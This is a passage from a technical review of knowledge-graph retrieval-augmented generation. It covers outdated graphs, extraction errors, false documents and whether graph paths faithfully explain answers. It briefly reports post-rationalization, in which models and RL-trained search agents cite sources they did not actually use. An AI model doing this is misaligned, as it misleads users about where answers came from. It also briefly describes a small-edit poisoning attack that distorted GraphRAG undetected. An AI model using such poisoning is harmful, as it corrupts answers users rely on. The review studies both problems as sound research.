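Researchers created all the gaps described so far by deleting facts. A graph such as Freebase, which volunteers no longer update, mostly lacks facts because the world has changed. Neither patterns in an old graph nor an old model's memory can be expected to supply these facts. *Debate over Mixed-knowledge* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2025), published at the AAAI conference in 2026, introduced IKGWQ, a test set built around such gaps.

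The researchers took entities from WebQSP and CWQ questions and retrieved current descriptions of them from Wikipedia. A language model wrote questions about facts that Freebase lacks, and people then filtered, rewrote and checked them. Of the 200 questions, 162 need a relation that is missing from Freebase, and 38 need a missing entity. Almost half require three hops.

One question is which film with Armie Hammer was selected for preservation in the US National Film Registry. Freebase links Hammer to *The Social Network* but doesn't record the film's selection. The researchers' own system, DoM, uses one agent to search the graph, another to search Wikipedia and a third to compare their answers. For this question, the graph agent found the film and the Wikipedia agent found that it had been selected.

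With DeepSeek-V3, the systems answered the following shares of the questions correctly:

| System | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting, no retrieval | 51.0% |
| Think-on-Graph | 46.5% |
| Generate-on-Graph | 49.5% |
| DoM, with the graph and Wikipedia | 84.5% |

Searching the outdated graph was no better than ignoring it, and filling its gaps from the model's memory didn't help. On a sample of 100 questions, Generate-on-Graph lowered GPT-4o's score from 58% to 45%. DoM had a large lead partly because the questions came from Wikipedia and it was the only system that could search Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues found that DoM, when limited to the graph, did about as well as the model without retrieval.

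The results also depend heavily on the model. Generate-on-Graph answered 13.5% of these questions correctly with Qwen2.5-7B in Kang and colleagues' test, and 60.3% with the much newer GPT-5.2 in *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (Wang, Wang and Yu, 2026). The newer model has probably learned many of the updates. In the same experiment, Think-on-Graph scored 58.6% and DoM without Wikipedia 59.1%, so the choice among these three methods made little difference. The researchers' own system, which trains a graph neural network to pass on the structure around an entity as well as its direct links, scored highest at 65.5%. That is still 19 points below DoM's score with the older DeepSeek-V3 and access to Wikipedia.

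## Wrong facts in graphs extracted from text

A language model that extracts a graph from documents can write false triples as well as leave facts out. A false triple looks the same as a true one, so a search can follow it without any sign of a problem. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Worry About Quality*, took 200 questions from each of MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA and checked the triples that different models had extracted from the sentences needed for the answers. Stronger and weaker models made similar kinds of errors, but in different proportions.

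### Five kinds of extraction error

The table shows the paper's main error types, using invented sentences about Northlight.

| Error | Source text | What the model extracts |
|---|---|---|
| Relation too general | "Ana Ruiz, born in Orvale, trained as an actor." | associatedWith(Ana Ruiz, Orvale) |
| Wrong entity | "Ana Ruiz's daughter was born in Brask during the filming." | bornIn(Ana Ruiz, Brask) |
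| Reversed meaning | "Contrary to some maps, Orvale does not lie on the Aber." | liesOn(Orvale, Aber) |
| Missing link | "Ana Ruiz, born in Orvale, trained as an actor." | Only trainedAs(Ana Ruiz, actor) |
| Dropped qualifier | "Until engineers moved the river in 1911, Orvale lay on the Wess." | liesOn(Orvale, Wess) |

Vague relations, wrong entities and reversed meanings keep the graph connected but change what the connections mean. Ma, Qin and colleagues call the result retrieval drift, in which the search moves to a wrong entity and the later hops start from there. In one of their examples, a report does not find a link between a drug and strokes, but the extracted triple links them.

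Missing links and dropped qualifiers cause a different problem, which the researchers call retrieval hallucination. The search ranks the candidates it has and continues from the best one, even if none has any support, so the result can look like a complete chain. The harm from a dropped qualifier depends on the question. The triple "Elon Musk founded SpaceX" is still true without the year 2002, but it can't answer a question about when the company was founded.

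### One false edge

Suppose the extraction model produces bornIn(Ana Ruiz, Brask) from the sentence about the daughter and misses Ruiz's own birthplace. The graph then contains this path:

Northlight → directedBy → Ana Ruiz → bornIn → Brask → liesOn → Tell

The wrong paths in earlier examples went through filmedIn or livesIn, so a model could reject them by comparing the relations with the question. This path has exactly the relations that the question requires. Reasoning on Graphs could propose the correct plan, (directedBy, bornIn, liesOn), and still reach the wrong river, the Tell. A model that receives only these triples has no sign of the error, so it will probably give the wrong answer confidently.

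The source sentence is about Ruiz's daughter, so it would expose the error, but the generator receives that sentence only in systems that pass on the original text, such as HippoRAG 2.

### How errors add up along a chain

Wrong facts add up along a chain in the same way as missing ones. If each fact is correct with probability a, and errors are independent, a chain of n facts is wholly correct with probability aⁿ:

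| Accuracy per fact | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |

Real errors are probably not independent, since a confusing document can produce several at once. At 90% accuracy per fact, the share of correct three-fact chains could be anywhere from 70%, if no chain contains more than one error, to 90%, if the facts in each chain are either all correct or all wrong. The share of correct answers can differ from the share of correct chains, because a model may have learned the answer in training or may reach it from other information.

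Ma, Qin and colleagues tested retrieval on 100 MuSiQue questions with at least three hops. When a program chose triples only by their similarity to the question for each hop, the share of retrieved evidence that didn't match the needed evidence grew quickly from hop to hop. Switching to the researchers' own method after one or two hops lowered that share again, so a search can sometimes recover from an early mistake.

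### Checking each hop before continuing

Their method, CS-RAG, decides at each hop whether to rely on the graph:

1. A language model rewrites the question as triples with unknowns, as in Zarrinkia's tests, starting with directedBy(Northlight, ?person). It also lists three or four ways of wording each relation.
2. For the first triple, a program collects the edges around Northlight and keeps those whose relations match one of the wordings. A reranking model scores these candidates.
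3. If the scores clearly favour one candidate, the program continues from the best candidates to the next triple. Otherwise, it retrieves text passages about the unresolved triple and doesn't continue through the graph from there.
4. The generator reads the retrieved passages, including the source passages of the triples that the search used.

To decide whether the scores are clear enough, the program converts them to probabilities p that add up to 1 and calculates the effective number of candidates,

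N = 1 / Σ p².

If Orvale has a probability of 80% and Brask 20%, N is 1 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5. At 60% and 40%, N is about 1.9. The researchers used limits of 1.5 for MuSiQue, 1.6 for 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.0 for HotpotQA. With a limit of 1.6, the program would accept the first result and consult the text for the second.

This formula measures whether one candidate stands out, not whether it is correct. If bornIn(Ana Ruiz, Brask) were the only birthplace in the graph, Brask would stand out even if it were wrong, and the search would continue to the Tell.

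The researchers tested the check on 200 questions from each of three data sets, using graphs from five extraction models. The ranges below cover all three data sets.

| Extraction model | Hops resolved from the graph | Share of those that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.8–18.4% | 88.8–95.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.5–38.9% | 86.5–92.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 30.4–52.7% | 84.8–90.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.9–61.5% | 88.0–93.6% |
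| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.9–60.4% | 82.5–91.3% |

CS-RAG tolerates bad graphs largely by using text instead. The check kept most wrong hops out, even with the weakest extraction model, but it did so by sending more than four-fifths of that model's hops to text retrieval. Even with GPT-4o-mini's graphs, it sent between 38% and 55% of hops to text retrieval.

This keeps CS-RAG's answers stable when the graph is worse. When a graph from Qwen3-14B replaced one from GPT-4o-mini, CS-RAG's F1 on HotpotQA fell only from 69.8 to 68.0, while LightRAG's fell from 26.9 to 14.8. LightRAG is a weak baseline, though, because it did badly even with the better graph.

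In tests of C2RAG, an earlier version of the system, removing the check so that the search always continued through the graph lowered F1 on MuSiQue from 46.1 to 40.4. Choosing triples by general similarity instead of matching them to the rewritten question lowered F1 to 39.5. When the researchers corrupted between 5% and 20% of the graph around the important entities for 100 MuSiQue questions, C2RAG's scores fell more slowly than those of other graph systems. So the quality of a graph matters less if the system keeps the original text and can return to it.

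### Is entity resolution the source of the gain?

Another approach is to repair the graph before searching it. In *Less is More*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) focus on duplicate entities and argue that GraphRAG without entity resolution is no better than plain RAG.

Suppose a program extracts triples from each passage but never merges entities, even those with identical names. The passage about the film's director produces a small graph with nodes for Northlight and Ana Ruiz. The passage about Ruiz's birth produces another, with a second node for Ana Ruiz and one for Orvale. No edge connects the two graphs, so a search can only return parts of individual passages. The graph therefore adds nothing to plain RAG, which already returns individual passages.

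The paper calls this an intuitive argument, not a formal proof. The argument explains well why a path across documents needs some way of recognizing the same entity in different documents. But merging is not the only way. HippoRAG 2 instead adds edges between similar names. Most systems also merge identical names already, so the argument doesn't show that merging more entities would improve their answers.

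Zheng and colleagues tested that with DEG-RAG, which merges entities with similar embeddings until the graph has 40% fewer entities. A language model then rates every triple from 0 to 1 for plausibility, and DEG-RAG deletes those below 0.2. Together, the two steps removed 26% to 62% of the relations.

The researchers asked 125 questions about each of four document collections. A language model compared the answers from the original and cleaned graphs, with each pair presented in both orders. The table gives the cleaned graph's overall win rate.

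| System | Agriculture | Computer science | Law | Mixed topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightRAG | 57.6% | 58.4% | 51.6% | 54.0% |
| First HippoRAG | 51.8% | 50.4% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local search | 52.8% | 53.2% | 55.2% | 57.6% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, global search | 52.6% | 51.8% | 52.4% | 50.6% |

The cleaned graph never lost overall, which suggests a small benefit. However, each win rate is based on about 250 judgments, so chance alone could produce one as high as about 56%, and only three of the 16 are higher. LightRAG's result on law is also doubtful, because the paper reports 57.6% for the same comparison in another table. Longer answers don't seem to explain LightRAG's gains, since the total length of its answers hardly changed.

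As in Edge and colleagues' original test, the judge didn't see the documents, so it could easily have missed errors that the cleaning introduced.

Some of the merges were wrong. The method correctly combined "Linear Regression" with "linear regression", but it also merged naive Bayes and support vector machines into "Decision Tree", although these are three different machine-learning methods. The 40% reduction is a target chosen in advance, so the program may keep merging after it runs out of true duplicates. It might merge Orvale and Brask because both are small river towns, and the path from Ana Ruiz would then lead to both the Sorn and the Tell.

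Even so, merging 70% of the entities in the law and mixed collections gave answers about as good as those from the original graphs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GraphRAG can tolerate some excessive merging. That may hold for broad questions, but a question about one town depends on keeping that town separate from other towns in the graph.

### Deleting facts that look doubtful

In Zheng and colleagues' tests, merging entities helped more than deleting triples, though removing either step made results worse. The paper's examples of deleted triples show a weakness in the method, which is that the language model rates each triple without the passage it came from and has to rely on what it learned in training.

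One deleted triple linked Michael Scott, described in the extracted text as a defendant accused of securities violations, to a lawsuit by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The model gave the triple a score of 0.1 because Michael Scott is a character in the television series *The Office*. It gave the same score to a triple that listed "Turtle" as a borrower in a financial agreement, because turtles don't borrow money. Each name probably referred to a real person or company in the documents.

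A filter that judges triples by plausibility tends to remove unfamiliar facts, which are often the ones users need retrieval for. Checking each triple against its source passage would be safer. It could catch an error like bornIn(Ana Ruiz, Brask), which is plausible and would probably pass the filter.

### Thirty noise paths and a small loss

Guo, Shomer and colleagues leave the graph unchanged and filter the paths retrieved for each question. Their system, GraphRAG-FI, first keeps roughly the 40 to 50 paths with the highest attention scores, which indicate how strongly each part of the prompt influences the generator's processing. A language model then selects the best of these, and the prompt lists them as high priority, with the others below as additional material.

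To test the filter, the researchers had a GPT model write 30 irrelevant or incorrect paths and added them to those Reasoning on Graphs had retrieved. The generator was a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. "Hits" uses the loose scoring rule.

| Paths in the prompt | WebQSP, hits | WebQSP, F1 | CWQ, hits | CWQ, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paths | 86.73% | 70.75 | 61.91% | 54.95 |
| With 30 noise paths | 85.87% | 68.81 | 60.49% | 53.72 |
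| With noise, then filtered | 86.61% | 73.01 | 61.91% | 55.67 |

On CWQ, adding the 30 noise paths lowered hits by only 1.4 points and F1 by 1.2, a relative loss of a little over 2%. When Luo, Li and colleagues instead replaced the same system's paths with random ones, its F1 on WebQSP fell by half. The noise paths did less harm because they left the correct paths in the prompt, where the generator could still find them.

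The noise also arrived after the search, so it couldn't misdirect the search. In the Northlight example, adding 30 paths about glassworks and actors would leave the path to the Sorn intact, but changing the single bornIn edge would replace it with a convincing path to the Tell. The number of wrong facts therefore matters less than whether they replace the facts the answer depends on.

The filter also helped when no noise was added, raising F1 on CWQ from 54.95 to 57.25. The complete GraphRAG-FI system also adds answers that the generator gives confidently without the graph. This raised hits slightly, from 63.86% to 64.82%, but lowered F1 to 55.12. Adding answers from memory gives the system more chances to include a correct one, but it can also add wrong ones.

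### When the documents themselves are wrong

Perfect extraction doesn't help if the source text is false. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues, 2026) tested Microsoft GraphRAG with irrelevant documents and with false ones. For each question, GPT-4o-mini built a small graph from five retrieved documents. The researchers compared plain RAG with four prompts that used the graph. The table shows accuracy, using the best graph prompt in each case, which favours the graph.

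| Test | GPT-3.5, plain RAG | GPT-3.5, best graph version | GPT-4o-mini, plain RAG | GPT-4o-mini, best graph version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining documents, no noise | 55.0% | 86.9% | 82.0% | 87.9% |
| Combining documents, 40% noise | 34.0% | 78.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% |
| Documents with false facts | 9.0% | 24.2% | 71.0% | 35.4% |

The graph helped both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini combine information from several documents, even when some of the material was irrelevant. It helped GPT-3.5 much more. On simpler questions with noisy documents, the graph improved GPT-4o-mini's accuracy only at the lowest noise level, 20%.

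False documents reversed the result for GPT-4o-mini. It answered 96% of these questions correctly without any documents, 71% with plain RAG and between 0% and 35% with the graph. The graph may have done worse because it reduces a suspicious passage to a plain statement, which gives the model fewer clues that something is wrong. The prompts also matter. The version that scored 0% restricted the model to the external documents, so it could hardly contradict them, while the best version also allowed it to use its memory.

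With GPT-4o-mini, that version also detected the presence of errors in every case, compared with 77% for plain RAG. It reportedly corrected 86% of the errors it detected, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 35%. A warning that the documents contain errors is useful, but the answer given with it may still be wrong.

A model scores higher on this test if it relies on its memory over the documents, because its memory was nearly always correct. It would have no such memory of a company's private files. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini are also far weaker than the models of late 2026, which might detect more contradictions.

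Some errors could be deliberate. Building a graph can weaken some older attacks on RAG, because a planted passage may no longer reach the generator in its original wording. But a false or broken connection can affect every question that relies on it. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) lowered the accuracy of Microsoft GraphRAG from 95% to 50% by changing less than 0.05% of the source text. The existing defences they tested did not detect the changes. If outsiders can edit the documents used to build a graph, the organization building it therefore needs to control and review even very small changes to them.

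## Whether a graph path explains the answer

Showing people the graph path behind an answer might help them catch errors like these, but only if the path has something to do with the answer. A displayed path raises three separate questions:

- **Existence:** Is every triple on the path in the graph?
- **Support:** Do the triples together establish the answer?
- **Cause:** Did the model give this answer because of the path?

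A program can check existence by looking up the triples, and designers of path-planning systems such as Reasoning on Graphs often mean little more than this by "faithful". To judge support, someone has to compare the path with the question and the triples with their sources. Cause is the hardest to establish, because a model's text doesn't reveal where the answer came from. The Northlight question can produce several combinations:

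| Answer | Displayed path | Exists? | Supports the answer? | Caused the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorn | Through Ana Ruiz and Orvale, and the model relied on it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sorn | Through Ana Ruiz and Orvale, but the model answered from memory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tell | Through the filming location, and the model relied on it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sorn | Through Ana Ruiz and Orvale, but the model supplied the last triple without a source | No | Only if that triple is true | Possibly |

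An answer from memory is especially hard to detect when the model cites a correct path for it. Suppose a model learned in training that Ruiz comes from a town on the Sorn. It receives the path through Orvale, answers "the Sorn" and cites the path. A user who checks all three triples finds nothing wrong, even though the model would have given the same answer without the path.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls it post-rationalization when a model settles on an answer first and then looks for a source that supports it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful in this way on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents trained with reinforcement learning to give correct answers. These agents post-rationalized about as often as the model they came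 from, and one did so slightly more often. That isn't surprising, since a correct answer earned the same reward whether it came from a source or from memory. Both studies used text passages, so the rate for graph paths could differ.

### Removing part of the path

If a fact influenced an answer, removing the fact should sometimes change the answer. Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues (2025), in *KGRAG-Ex*, tested this with a medical graph of about 53,000 entities and 133,000 relations, which a language model had extracted from articles. Their system works as follows:

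1. A language model picks out the entities in a question, and a program finds the shortest path between them in the graph.
2. The system turns the path into ordinary sentences and uses them as context for the answer.
3. A program removes one entity, relation or triple from the path, and the model answers again.
4. The program repeats this for the other parts of the path. The part that changes the answer most often counts as the most important.

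The researchers compared the three kinds of removal on multiple-choice questions. Of 128 examples from MedMCQA, which uses medical entrance exams, removing a triple had the most effect in 57, removing an entity in 41 and removing a relation in 30. On MMLU, a broader exam-style test, the numbers were 23, 6 and 8. Removing a triple is expected to have the most effect because it takes away more information. The paper doesn't report how often no removal changed the answer, which would help show how often the model didn't need the path. It also doesn't name the model that answered the questions.

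The method needs about 20 model calls per question. RAG-Ex, an earlier method that removes small pieces of the retrieved text, needed more than 60.

One of the paper's examples shows how a path can cause an answer without supporting it. The model had to classify a baby's underdeveloped lungs, caused by a lack of amniotic fluid that resulted from missing kidneys. Doctors call this a sequence, but the model chose "an association". The path connected the lungs to the fluid through high blood pressure in the newborn's lungs, which is irrelevant to the classification. When the program removed that condition, the model switched to the correct answer.

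The system's explanation for users describes the blood pressure condition as the most important for answering the question. The condition was influential, but it seems to have led the model to the wrong answer. Oddly, removing only the relation between the condition and the lack of fluid changed the answer, but removing the whole triple that contained this relation didn't. The model may have been reacting to the broken wording of the incomplete path, or the change may have been chance.

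A useful control is to remove something else and see whether that has the same effect. In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) did this with a Mistral Small 4 agent that searched a graph built from Wikipedia passages. They excluded questions that the model had answered correctly without retrieval, which left 25 questions.

| What the agent could use | Correct answers |
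|---|---|
| The complete graph | 76% |
| The graph without the entities it had cited | 36% |
| The graph without a random set of uncited material of the same size | 84% |
| Only the entities it had cited | 68% |

The cited entities clearly mattered, because removing other material did no harm. Still, six of the 19 correct answers stayed correct without the cited entities. The agent visited about 12 entities per question and cited about two, so it may have found other evidence nearby. A version that had to submit its evidence before answering fell from 80% to 28% when it had only its cited entities, because its citations had left out much of what it needed. With 25 questions, each one is worth four percentage points, so only the large differences mean much.

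### What XGRAG's score measures

Multiple-choice answers either change or stay the same, but a written answer can change slightly. Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, therefore measure how far its meaning moves. If a₀ is the original answer and a\_p the answer without component p, the importance of p is

Imp(p) = 1 − sim(a₀, a\_p),

where sim is the similarity of the two answers' embeddings. If removing Orvale produces an answer with a similarity of 0.2 to the original, Orvale's importance is 0.8. The program then divides all the scores for a question by the highest one.

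The Deutsche Bank researchers used LightRAG and five open models with four to eight billion parameters. They selected stories to test and took questions from NarrativeQA, FairyTaleQA and TriviaQA. The system merges entities with similar names before removing anything, because a duplicate could otherwise supply the removed information.

| Method | What it removes | F1 (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| RAG-Ex | Words | 0.54 |
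| RAG-Ex | Sentences | 0.34 |
| XGRAG | Entities | 0.62 |
| XGRAG | Relations | 0.52 |

The paper's main result, a 14.81% improvement over RAG-Ex, is a relative increase from 0.54 to 0.62. When XGRAG removed relations instead of entities, it scored slightly below the better version of RAG-Ex.

The F1 score measures how well XGRAG's explanations match the parts of the graph most similar in meaning to the answer. Li and colleagues treated those parts as the correct explanation because they had no record of what the models had used, so the score doesn't measure whether XGRAG found the true causes of an answer. For the answer "the Sorn", the node for the river would count as relevant, but directedBy(Northlight, Ana Ruiz) might not, although the path needs it, so an explanation that correctly identified all three triples could lose points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on similarity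 may introduce bias.

Dividing by the highest score creates another problem, because the most influential component always gets a score of 1, even if removing it hardly changed the answer. This matters when a model has already learned the material, and several of the paper's tests use "Goldilocks and the Three Bears", which most language models have probably learned.

### Two paths to the same answer

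Removal can also miss a fact that the model used. Take the simpler question "Which river flows through the town where Ana Ruiz was born?" and suppose the graph contains these facts:

- a: bornIn(Ana Ruiz, Orvale)
- b: liesOn(Orvale, Sorn)
- c: birthTownRiver(Ana Ruiz, Sorn), from a biography that mentions the river but not the town

If facts a and b together give the answer, and c alone also gives it, the model can still reach the answer after a program removes any one of them. Testing the facts one at a time would therefore make all three appear unimportant, even if the model relied entirely on the graph. Removing a and c together would reveal that reliance, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly. A set of 20 facts has 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations.

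Real documents often repeat facts, so hiding one copy of a fact can leave the answer unchanged and make the evidence look unnecessary. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) found this for 41–56% of the items it examined in long visual documents. In those cases, hiding every copy did change the answer.

When a fact is missing from the prompt, a model can also supply it from memory, which editing the prompt can't erase. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether removing passages could show which claims came from the passages and which came from memory. The score was the chance that a method correctly ranks a random pair of claims, one of each kind, so guessing would score 0.5. Across six models, removing one passage scored 0.541 to 0.667, and removing all the passages scored 0.619 to 0.751. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that a model ignored a source.

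### Computing the answer with a database query

The cause is much easier to establish if a database computes the answer. El Amrani and Galárraga (2026), in *GraphRAGProv*, use a language model to prepare the graph and the query, but not to write the answer:

1. The model extracts triples from the passages and quotes the words behind each subject, relation and object. A program finds the exact position of each quotation.
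2. The model translates the question into SPARQL, a language for querying graphs.
3. The database runs the query and returns the answer, together with a record of the facts it used.

The record is a provenance polynomial. Multiplication means that the database used facts together, and addition means that they belong to alternative ways of reaching the answer. For the question about Ruiz's birthplace, a query that allows both routes would return the Sorn with the polynomial

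ab + c.

To see what happens when facts are missing, replace each available fact with 1 and each missing one with 0:

| Missing facts | Value of ab + c | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 1 + 1 = 2 | The answer remains, with two derivations |
| a | 0 × 1 + 1 = 1 | The answer remains because of c |
| c | 1 × 1 + 0 = 1 | The answer remains because of a and b |
| a and c | 0 × 1 + 0 = 0 | The answer is lost |

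The polynomial shows at once what would otherwise take several removal tests to find. It can also help estimate reliability. If each fact independently has a 90% chance of being true, a and b are both true with probability 81%, but at least one of the two derivations is entirely true with probability 1 − 0.19 × 0.1, or 98.1%.

A polynomial can also show which facts every derivation needs. *How and Why is An Answer (Still) Correct?* (2020) gives an example in which two sets of five facts lead to the same answer. The sets share three facts, so the polynomial has the form xyz(pq + rs). The answer can still be derived without p, but not without x, y or z.

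### Correct answers from wrong steps

El Amrani and Galárraga tested GraphRAGProv on 400 questions. A complete trace links every fact in the polynomial to its exact source text.

| Stage | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Query ran | 200 | 198 | 398 |
| Query returned an answer | 193 | 134 | 327 |
| Answer had a complete trace | 193 | 118 | 311 |

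These figures count all answers, correct or not. The test was also easier than normal use. The system received only the passages needed for each question, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which extracted the triples and wrote the queries, had access to the expected answer and the reasoning behind it. In practice, a system that relies only on queries may leave many questions unanswered. According to the same paper, KAG, another system that combines graph reasoning with text retrieval, used its graph to answer only 18% to 34% of the questions, depending on the test set.

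A complete trace doesn't guarantee that the source supports the answer. Asked which country the director of the film *Meesaya Murukku* is from, the system correctly answered India, but the source text describes the film as Indian, not the director. The extraction was wrong even though the quoted word was in the right place.

Another question asks when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* closed. The system gave the correct year, 1986, but the query named Acornsoft without checking that it published the game. The model may have supplied the name because it had seen the expected reasoning, or because it remembered the fact. Memory can therefore influence an answer through the query, even when a database does the final calculation.

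Users can find both errors by reading the query and the source text. A missing answer is harder to investigate because it has no polynomial. In one such case, the graph had two separate nodes for a man's father, one linked to the man and the other to the father's date of birth. El Amrani and Galárraga present these cases as examples and don't count how often each kind of error occurred.

An explanation can also leave out facts that are in the graph. Nasir, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *OntoKG-EQ*, checked whether the evidence delivered with each of 21 financial findings was enough to establish it. It was enough for 19. The evidence for the other two lacked trading volume figures, which they then added. A check of the whole graph would have missed this omission because the graph contained the figures.

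Computing answers with queries also works on curated graphs. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) describes a system that uses queries where possible and lets the language model take over when they fail. An answer scores 1 point if it comes entirely from the graph, 0.5 if the model combines partial results with its own knowledge, and 0 if it comes from the model's memory. On CWQ with GPT-4.1-mini, the system averaged 69.1% of the possible points, compared with 37.1% for Plan-on-Graph and 30.3% for Think-on-Graph. The scoring favours systems that finish with a query, but the results suggest that Think-on-Graph still relies heavily on the model's memory.

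### When the graph contradicts the model's memory

If the graph and the model's memory agree, the answer doesn't show which one the model used. Changing the graph makes them disagree. Dell’Oro, in *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, a 2026 master's thesis at the Polytechnic University of Milan, did this for 1,462 WebQSP questions. Dell'Oro replaced the correct answers throughout each question's graph, using four degrees of change:

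- **Slight, significant and comical:** A language model wrote increasingly different names. Years moved by 3, 30 or 100, and other numbers grew by a factor of 1.5, 3 or 50.
- **Incomprehensible:** A meaningless string of eight characters replaced each name.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano gave the altered answer from the graph and how often it gave the original one. The remaining answers matched neither.

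| Change | Graph-constrained reasoning: altered answer | Original answer | Reasoning on Graphs: altered answer | Original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 64% | 10% | 50% | 21% |
| Significant | 52% | 11% | 39% | 20% |
| Comical | 63% | 10% | 42% | 25% |
| Incomprehensible | 24% | 21% | 7% | 35% |

The model often followed the graph, but it also often didn't, even though it was instructed to use the paths. Meaningless strings had the least influence, perhaps because they looked like errors. Surprisingly, the model accepted comical changes slightly more often than significant ones.

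A missing path explains only some of the failures. In 70% to 86% of the errors on the altered graphs, the system had found a correct path to the altered answer but gave a different answer. A user would have seen a path that didn't support the answer they received. Dell'Oro also tested Think-on-Graph, but it produced no path for 77% of the questions with GPT-4.1-nano and 50% with GPT-4.1.

The larger GPT-4.1, tested on only 86 questions, didn't consistently follow the graph more often. With Reasoning on Graphs, it gave the altered answer 40–42% of the time when the changes were slight, significant or comical. When the graph contained meaningless strings, it gave the original answer 57% of the time.

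The thesis also measured the opposite problem, where a model keeps a wrong answer despite being given a correct path. This happened in 11% to 24% of the relevant cases, depending on the model and method. These figures are probably too high, because WebQSP's official answers are unreliable. Dell'Oro reviewed 100 answers that were marked wrong when the model had no graph, and judged 44 of them correct.

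### Confidence and the quality of the path

A model could warn users about a weak path by expressing less confidence. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust*, measured this with the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n\_m / n) · | accuracy\_m − confidence\_m |.

The program groups answers with similar confidence. For each group, it calculates the gap between accuracy and average confidence, then weights that gap by the group's share of the answers. If a system answers ten questions with 90% confidence and gets six right, the error is 30 percentage points.

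Ordinary KG-RAG with GPT-3.5 was badly overconfident. On one-hop questions from MetaQA, a test about films, it was right 55.4% of the time and its calibration error was 43.3 points. On three-hop questions, accuracy fell to 17.7% and the error rose to 82.1 points. These figures suggest that its average confidence was about 99% in both cases, barely changing as accuracy fell. Llama-3 was less overconfident on MetaQA, with errors of 26.4 points on one-hop questions and 24.2 points on three-hop questions.

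The researchers' own system, Ca2KG, prompts the model for an answer three times. The second prompt comes with the instruction to assume that the previous answer was wrong because the retrieved material was poor, and the third with the instruction to assume that the model used the material badly. With GPT-3.5 on MetaQA, Ca2KG lowered the calibration error to 6.7 points and raised accuracy to 87.6% on one-hop questions. On three-hop questions, the error fell to 5.5 points and accuracy rose to 89.6%.

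Ca2KG's confidence formula penalizes answers whose probabilities vary between prompts. But the instructions require the model to assign the same probabilities to all three prompts, so the penalty should always be zero. In effect, the confidence is the share of the three answers that agree. Low agreement can be a useful warning, but three identical answers can all come from the same false triple, such as bornIn(Ana Ruiz, Brask).

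The study doesn't directly show whether confidence tracks the quality of a path. It compares confidence with whether the answer is correct, and Ca2KG changes only what the prompts say about the path. A direct test would give the model good and bad paths for the same question and compare its confidence. The models tested, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3, are also old.

### Whether people make better judgments

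No published study appears to have tested whether people judge answers more accurately when they can see a knowledge-graph path. The participant ratings that Nasir and colleagues collected measured only which explanations people preferred, and their paper describes the benefit for human auditing as untested.

The closest evidence comes from graphs of a model's reasoning. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 204 people solve either logic puzzles in words or puzzles about visual patterns. Participants answered a question, read a model's reasoning and could then change their answer. Some saw the reasoning as text and others as a graph of claims, with lines for support and objection. The reasoning led to a wrong answer for five of the 15 questions.

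On the logic puzzles, people who saw graphs were 14.4 percentage points less likely to accept the model's wrong answers and 12.7 points more likely to replace them with correct ones. The benefit came from the hard questions. On the visual puzzles, graphs made people 23.3 points less likely to correct the model's errors and 18.6 points more likely to reject its correct answers.

People were less satisfied with graphs on the logic puzzles and more satisfied with them on the visual ones, which was the reverse of what helped them. So a survey showing that users like graph paths would be poor evidence that the paths help.

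A smaller study in *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) compared a graph of several models' reasoning with two other formats, a vote and a debate. The graph took the least effort, but participants understood the reasoning about equally well in all three formats. They correctly answered 82% of the questions about it with the graph, 82% with the vote and 79% with the debate.

These results may not carry over to paths of facts. A logic puzzle contains everything needed to check the reasoning, but someone who sees bornIn(Ana Ruiz, Brask) can't tell that it is false without looking at the source. *Trust Me on This* (2026) describes an experiment that could be adapted to graph paths. Participants choose which of two answers they trust more, then choose again after seeing truthful explanations of the answers' quality. The adapted test would also need wrong answers with convincing paths, because such paths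 could make the errors harder to notice.
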